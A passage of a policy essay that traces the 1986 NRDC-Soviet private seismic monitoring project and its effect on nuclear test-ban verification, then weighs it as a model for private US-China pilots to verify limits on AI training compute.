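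The yield estimate also depends on which part of the recording analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data give an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a narrower window of 3.7 milliseconds gives 60 kilotons. Analysts with experience of similar tests in similar rock can choose the right window. But the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods.

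Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations, such as its inability to detect secret tests, as virtues. They reasoned that the more time the two governments spent on techniques irrelevant to a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist demands for one. Gaffney opposed a test ban himself, so he had little reason to help NRDC's case.

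The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* gives the more usual explanation that ratification stalled until 1990 because the two countries disagreed about how to verify the treaty. They did disagree, but the White House also turned down a chance to get the data it complained of lacking. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, in effect taking over NRDC's work. Van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow gave every sign of accepting. The White House rejected the plan the same year Barker told senators that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose", then complained again about inadequate data. This is van der Vink and Paine's best evidence,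 because an administration whose main worry was verification would have wanted the stations.

### Visas for the Soviet seismologists

The administration also used the NRDC project to promote CORRTEX. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose the sites in Nevada. Cochran said that the government delayed their visas until after their planned departure, then allowed them to visit the sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration. Moscow would not allow this, and Igor Nersesov, the head of the Soviet field team, told reporters, "We are seismologists, not nuclear specialists," according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The visitors, who were limited to seven days in the country, went to California and chose the three sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

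In February 1987 a team from the University of Nevada installed temporary instruments at these sites without their Soviet partners. NRDC then invited three Soviet seismologists to work on the stations for two months, and the government imposed the same conditions. Velikhov tried to get round the problem by holding a workshop in Moscow on 12 February where Soviet experts would discuss CORRTEX. He invited specialists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, but they did not come.

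The administration was divided over the project. In late 1986 NRDC said it was getting quiet help from inside the executive branch and was willing to hand the whole project over to the government. But the visa condition stayed in place until April 1988, when the State Department let Soviet scientists do fieldwork in Nevada for the first time (*U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*, Los Angeles Times). By then Moscow had agreed to a government experiment using CORRTEX, so Washington had less to gain from the restriction, which may be why it relented.

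### Stations and experiments after 1987

The project's clearest effect was the Joint Seismic Program of April 1988, in which IRIS and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up stations across the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine write that IRIS sought the agreement after the NRDC project showed that Moscow would now allow such stations. Van der Vink worked for IRIS and was well placed to know its reasons. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* explains that the two efforts were also closely linked technically, because the NRDC team had built its stations to the specifications of IRIS's planned global network. By 1993, 11 stations were running and seven more were to follow. The evidence supports the claim that the NRDC project led to the joint programme, although the programme required much less of governments than a test ban did.

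The evidence that the project influenced the Joint Verification Experiment is weaker. On 16 July 1986, a week after the first NRDC station opened, the White House announced that American and Soviet experts would meet to discuss nuclear testing. The timing suggests a connection, but the evidence shows only that the announcement followed the opening, and the administration had been asking for such talks since 1983. In 1984 Reagan had proposed that experts from each country measure tests at the other's site, which is essentially what the two governments did in the experiment four years later. *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Study on Soviet-United States Nuclear Testing Cooperation* (Reagan, 1986) notes that Congress had also ordered the administration to study joint seismic monitoring in a defence law for fiscal 1986.

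Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment at their December 1987 summit, to help settle how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, according to Reagan's statement of 17 August 1988. Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement on 30 May 1988, according to *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. American and Soviet teams then measured a nuclear test in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk in September.

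Washington had wanted something like this all along, so the question is why Moscow accepted it. NRDC may have made that easier by getting Soviet officials used to American instruments in Kazakhstan. Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part in the government experiment, had attended the NRDC negotiations in May 1986. But a Soviet foreign ministry official gave Paine a different explanation in 1990. The official said that after the moratorium failed to change Washington's position, Moscow avoided offending the Reagan and Bush administrations because it wanted agreements on strategic and conventional forces.

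Paine regards the experiment as an attempt to take "the baton" from NRDC and give it to people who wanted testing to continue. If he is right, the project influenced the administration by pushing officials towards a rival programme that delayed a ban. The evidence is consistent with such an influence but doesn't establish that NRDC prompted the experiment.

The Nevada measurements were awkward for CORRTEX's supporters. The Washington Post reported that two CORRTEX cables gave yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency Tass reported a seismic estimate of 140. Paine takes this as proof that seismology was more accurate, but one explosion could not settle which method was better, and all three figures are consistent with a legal test given CORRTEX's stated error.

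In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Amramina and Pilipenko note that it allowed on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting the test. The NRDC project had set a precedent for in-country stations, so it may have contributed to those terms. The record does not show that the project caused ratification, which followed the government experiment, an exchange of data on past tests, and years of official talks. Ratification did not bring a ban on testing much closer at first. The Bush administration told the Senate it would need an undefined period of experience with the treaty before considering further limits.

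### How testing stopped

Public protest did more than the seismologists to end testing in Kazakhstan. In February 1989, two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, and a cloud drifted over the town of Shagan, about 70 kilometres from the test site. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called a meeting in Alma-Ata to demand the site's closure, and 5,000 people came at two days' notice. Early in 1990 Moscow announced that it would move testing to the Arctic over three years, but it had already held its last test in Kazakhstan, on 19 October 1989. The site closed permanently in August 1991. There is good evidence that the protests helped cause the closure, whereas the NRDC stations only preceded it.

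The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, and the US Congress voted to suspend American testing in September 1992. The US law imposed a nine-month pause, then allowed at most 15 tests until 1996, when testing would end unless another country kept testing. This conditional design resembled that of the 1986 House measure, and some of the same people had campaigned for both.

By 1992, however, the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia and France had suspended their own tests, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme had made the spread of nuclear weapons a more urgent worry. George H. W. Bush had tried to prevent the law by offering to limit tests to six a year. He signed it shortly before the presidential election because it was part of a larger funding bill he chose not to veto. The NRDC project contributed to the 1992 law only indirectly, by helping an earlier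 version of the idea pass the House.

The last decision on American tests depended on whether the weapons needed more testing. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists spent two days discussing the remaining tests with the leaders of the Energy Department and its weapons laboratories. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then concluded that the country did not need any of them for safety or reliability. This supports van der Vink and Paine's view of what the real obstacle had been, since seismic monitoring could not have helped her decide that question.

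The 1992 law also led to negotiations on the comprehensive test ban that Bill Clinton signed in 1996. The NRDC stations preceded that treaty but did little to bring it about. They led to the larger seismic network, which van der Vink and Paine expected to provide a technical basis for monitoring a ban, but the political decision to negotiate had other causes. The US Senate has never approved the treaty.

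### The Black Sea experiment

In 1989, NRDC and the Soviet Academy used the same approach to test the detection of nuclear warheads on ships. The Soviet government wanted the next strategic arms treaty to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The US government objected that inspectors could not tell them from conventional missiles without intrusive checks. When the Soviet government proposed a joint experiment in 1988, the State Department replied that it was "not interested" and that shielding and radiation from ships' reactors would make the detectors ineffective.

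On 5 July 1989 Velikhov got the use of the cruiser Slava, off Yalta, for a day. American scientists recorded gamma rays from a nuclear warhead on board, and a Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from as far as 70 metres away. The arms treaty still did not include a verified limit on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. In June 1990 the United States accepted a political commitment to keep no more than 880 of these missiles on each side, and in 1991 both countries removed them from their ships and submarines as the Soviet Union collapsed. Von Hippel describes these later steps but offers no evidence that the experiment caused them.

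## The case as a model for US–China AI verification

Researchers who want to make AI agreements verifiable often cite the history of nuclear testing, but they seem to have almost entirely overlooked the NRDC project. Most cite the Joint Verification Experiment instead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, credit it with helping to advance arms control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses it to show that adversaries can develop verification methods together while competing over the technology itself. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which describes a hardware company's own work on the problem, cites both it and Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme on detecting nuclear tests.

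Others draw on nuclear verification more broadly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds grounds for "qualified optimism" about verifying limits on AI development that uses large amounts of computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the nuclear non-proliferation regime and its inspectors as a widely used reference point. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that a network of about 300 stations made the comprehensive test ban possible. That overstates the network's role, since the US government resisted a ban for years for reasons that seismologists could not address.

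These are all official efforts. The Joint Verification Experiment is good evidence that rival governments can test verification tools together once both want to, but the NRDC project is the obvious precedent for the idea that private experts can start before their governments are ready.

### What a private demonstration could settle

Measurements from the NRDC stations replaced some disputed assumptions about seismic noise and rock. A privately run pilot project could do the same for some of the broad claims people now make about AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This may be right for AI's effects in general, but a small team can test a narrower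 claim, such as whether a group of chips ran only the model its owner declared.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking in the same interview as Fist, says that engineers should build the tools before governments agree on what to limit. Negotiators would then know which promises they could check.

Bucknall and colleagues add that verification research is relatively safe for rivals to share because it mostly confirms what one party has already stated, and a better way to measure a training run's compute probably won't help anyone train a better model. They also warn that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and weaknesses, and that a partner could hide a flaw in the verification system and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the system openly and paying people to find flaws.

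### Talks and test racks

Track II dialogues, in which unofficial experts from different countries discuss policy, are the most established private contacts between the United States and China on AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it lets experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He and his colleague Ryan Hass describe discussions and policy ideas but no technical tests. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists. Their Venice meeting highlighted verification research as a possible area for cooperation, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Both dialogues resemble the May 1986 workshop in Moscow more than the seismic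 stations that followed it.

The hardware work is more like the seismic stations, but it has no visible Chinese participation. Amodo is building a pilot that uses recomputation to check a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the rack, so that a checker can rerun some of the work and see whether the results match. This most directly tests whether the chips are running the declared model. Amodo hopes such tools can also support claims that chips are only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones, or that a training run is following agreed code and data.

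Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a testbed of Nvidia H100 server racks inside a research cluster. Its pilot tests whether verification mechanisms survive deliberate attack, so it covers more than one possible claim. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's design is better than NRDC's in testing against an adversary, because nobody in Kazakhstan was trying to hide an explosion from the seismologists. Amodo's account names no Chinese partner for either pilot. Both pilots could show that a method works, but neither yet gives Chinese experts a reason to trust it or Americans experience of using it in China.

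### The official dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI. Semafor reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted the talks to produce best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors". China's commerce ministry said the first session was part of trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

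The White House calls the U.S.–China AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent planned to use the November round to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

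Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether another round of the dialogue has taken place. A caption in a Caixin opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as due that month.

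So far the governments have announced no limit that either could break, so there is nothing to verify. The alert channel depends on each country reporting its own incidents. Without a defined limit to check, a private pilot is harder to design than the NRDC project was, because the seismologists knew what they had to detect. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most.

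A private group could at least supply engineers. Hass calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. R Street, a free-market think tank, complains in *AI Dialogue with China* that Beijing sent diplomats without technical expertise. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. However, they think the talks should remain a modest exchange of best practices and avoid anything like arms control.

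### Two arguments against the model

R Street supports dialogue but opposes binding limits, because it thinks nobody could tell whether China was complying. It argues that the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and that a compliant research programme would be "indistinguishable" from one that broke a treaty. R Street compares this with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated by building a huge secret weapons programme while other countries held back.

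R Street is right that capability is hard to measure. A treaty could instead limit something easier to count, such as chips or training compute, but that limit may not achieve its purpose. As methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same compute, and they can add abilities after training by letting a model reason for longer. A monitor might correctly report that everyone had stayed under the limit while capabilities passed the level it was meant to prevent. This part of R Street's objection would remain even if a pilot measured compute perfectly.

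Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Even if a data centre reported only its total chip use, a rival could combine those reports with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. Better analysis, perhaps by AI, would extract more from the same data. The monitored country would release less in response, leaving more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home could then use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspection, which would increase the fear of spying.

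AI monitors could leak sensitive information. The NRDC project had a milder version of this problem, which the Soviet military solved by sealing the instruments before each test. AI monitors would need a more precise solution, because a data centre might be doing sensitive work all year. Daley calls the requirement "filterability", meaning that the system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the monitored country check what the monitor collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile government.

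Although he is wary of monitoring, Daley recommends something close to the NRDC approach. He wants joint tests before governments harden their positions, in short cycles that could begin as "parallel national or unofficial exercises". Laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each monitoring system detects, how much information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. The tests would require disclosed funding, agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat, and independent replication. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to monitor the comprehensive test ban, though he thinks AI verification cannot wait that long.

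### A declared limit on training compute

Daley's main example is an agreement to declare any training run above a set amount of compute, and to ban undeclared runs above it. Both countries could continue developing AI, but each would get warning of the other's largest projects. The compute in a run is roughly:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, for example, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips would reach it in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the training run achieves 40% of that.

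The NRDC stations could work about 200 kilometres from the test site because rock carried the signal to them. From outside a data centre, an observer can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and might estimate the number of chips and therefore the most computing the site could do. At full speed for 29 days, 100,000 chips could do at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the observer would not know whether they had trained a large model or answered customers' questions. The estimate is more useful for small sites, because 10,000 chips would take 116 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations even at perfect efficiency.

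For a large site, the monitor would need evidence from inside. Egan says that methods from early research can distinguish training from inference using signals such as a chip's energy use and activity, without looking at the data. Many US chips can also sign a record of the program they ran, if the owner turns this feature on. But a signed record from one chip does not show what other chips were doing. To rule out a secret run, the monitor would also need a fairly complete inventory of chips, and Egan thinks there is probably already a lot of untracked compute.

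For this reason, the Black Sea experiment, in which American scientists measured a warhead on a Soviet ship, may be a closer parallel than the stations. Fist's other example is CargoScan, an X-ray scanner at a Soviet missile factory that measured a missile's diameter without revealing the rest of its design. Fist said the two countries had developed it together, but the Center for Humane Technology later corrected this to say that the United States had developed it alone. AI monitors need a similarly selective tool for compute, and no pilot has yet shown that one would work across a whole country.

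Inspection inside a data centre also requires much more from the host government. Moscow had its own reasons to welcome foreign observers in 1986, but China has made no comparable public offer on AI, although its agreement to hold talks suggests some interest in reducing risk. A visiting team would have to find someone who could approve its work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation fails partly because responsibility is scattered among agencies, so an endorsement from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Velikhov could take the NRDC proposal to Gorbachev, and a US–China pilot would probably need a sponsor with similar access. An inspection of one civilian research cluster would be much easier to approve than a national inventory that included military chips, but it would show correspondingly less about whether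 a treaty could be verified.

Private companies own much of the leading AI hardware, which makes a small verification pilot easier to set up but a full system harder. In the nuclear case, governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so no manager at Semipalatinsk could have invited NRDC in. Fist estimates that large US cloud companies use about 70% of the chips in a market where Nvidia designs roughly 90% of them. A company could volunteer a cluster in the United States without a treaty. Fist also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all supported having the option of a global slowdown.

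But these companies have secrets to protect from one another as well as from China, and each volunteer sees only the computing done on its own machines. If a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally between two cloud companies, each records 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit. Someone has to combine the records to notice the violation. Daley proposes a jointly governed secretariat that would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. NRDC didn't have this problem, because three stations could record the same explosion without needing any records from the country that set it off.

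Even if a pilot solved all these problems, governments might still refuse a limit, as the Reagan administration refused a test ban. NIPP, a US national security think tank, argues that China is behind in advanced models and hardware and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. It also thinks that counting and capping makes little sense for a general-purpose technology. Better monitoring would not address either objection. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that Trump has similarly resisted calls for a slowdown, saying it would help China catch up.

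Daley's agreement would not require anyone to slow down, so it avoids some of this opposition, but he concedes that a country expecting a short lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival. Doubts about verification are a real obstacle for AI, probably a bigger one than they were for a test ban in 1986, but they are not the only one. A successful pilot would make it easier to tell which objection a government actually holds, as the offer of extra seismic stations did in 1987.

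### Export controls

In 1986 NRDC got its export licence in little more than a week. A private AI pilot would find it harder to get one, because the equipment it needs is at the centre of the dispute. The US government tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance, and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the dialogue. An American group taking a rack like Amodo's to China would probably need a licence and could easily be refused one.

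It could avoid shipping chips by working with hardware already in China, preferably Chinese designs, since a treaty would have to cover those too. The legal problem would remain. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers working with partners in rival countries may have to check sanctions lists and the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes encryption software. Verification systems rely heavily on cryptography, and unpublished details of how a chip protects secret data could be sensitive even if no hardware crosses a border. US rules generally don't restrict published research, so open methods would be easier to share than private technical help.

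The most feasible design is probably two pilot projects, one American and one Chinese, that follow the same published test plan and use chips in their own countries. The teams could exchange results and try to defeat each other's methods without exchanging hardware. Each team would still have to largely trust the other's account of its equipment until the two governments allowed visits, which could take time. In the 1980s, the US government used visa restrictions to keep Soviet seismologists away from the Nevada stations for well over a year.
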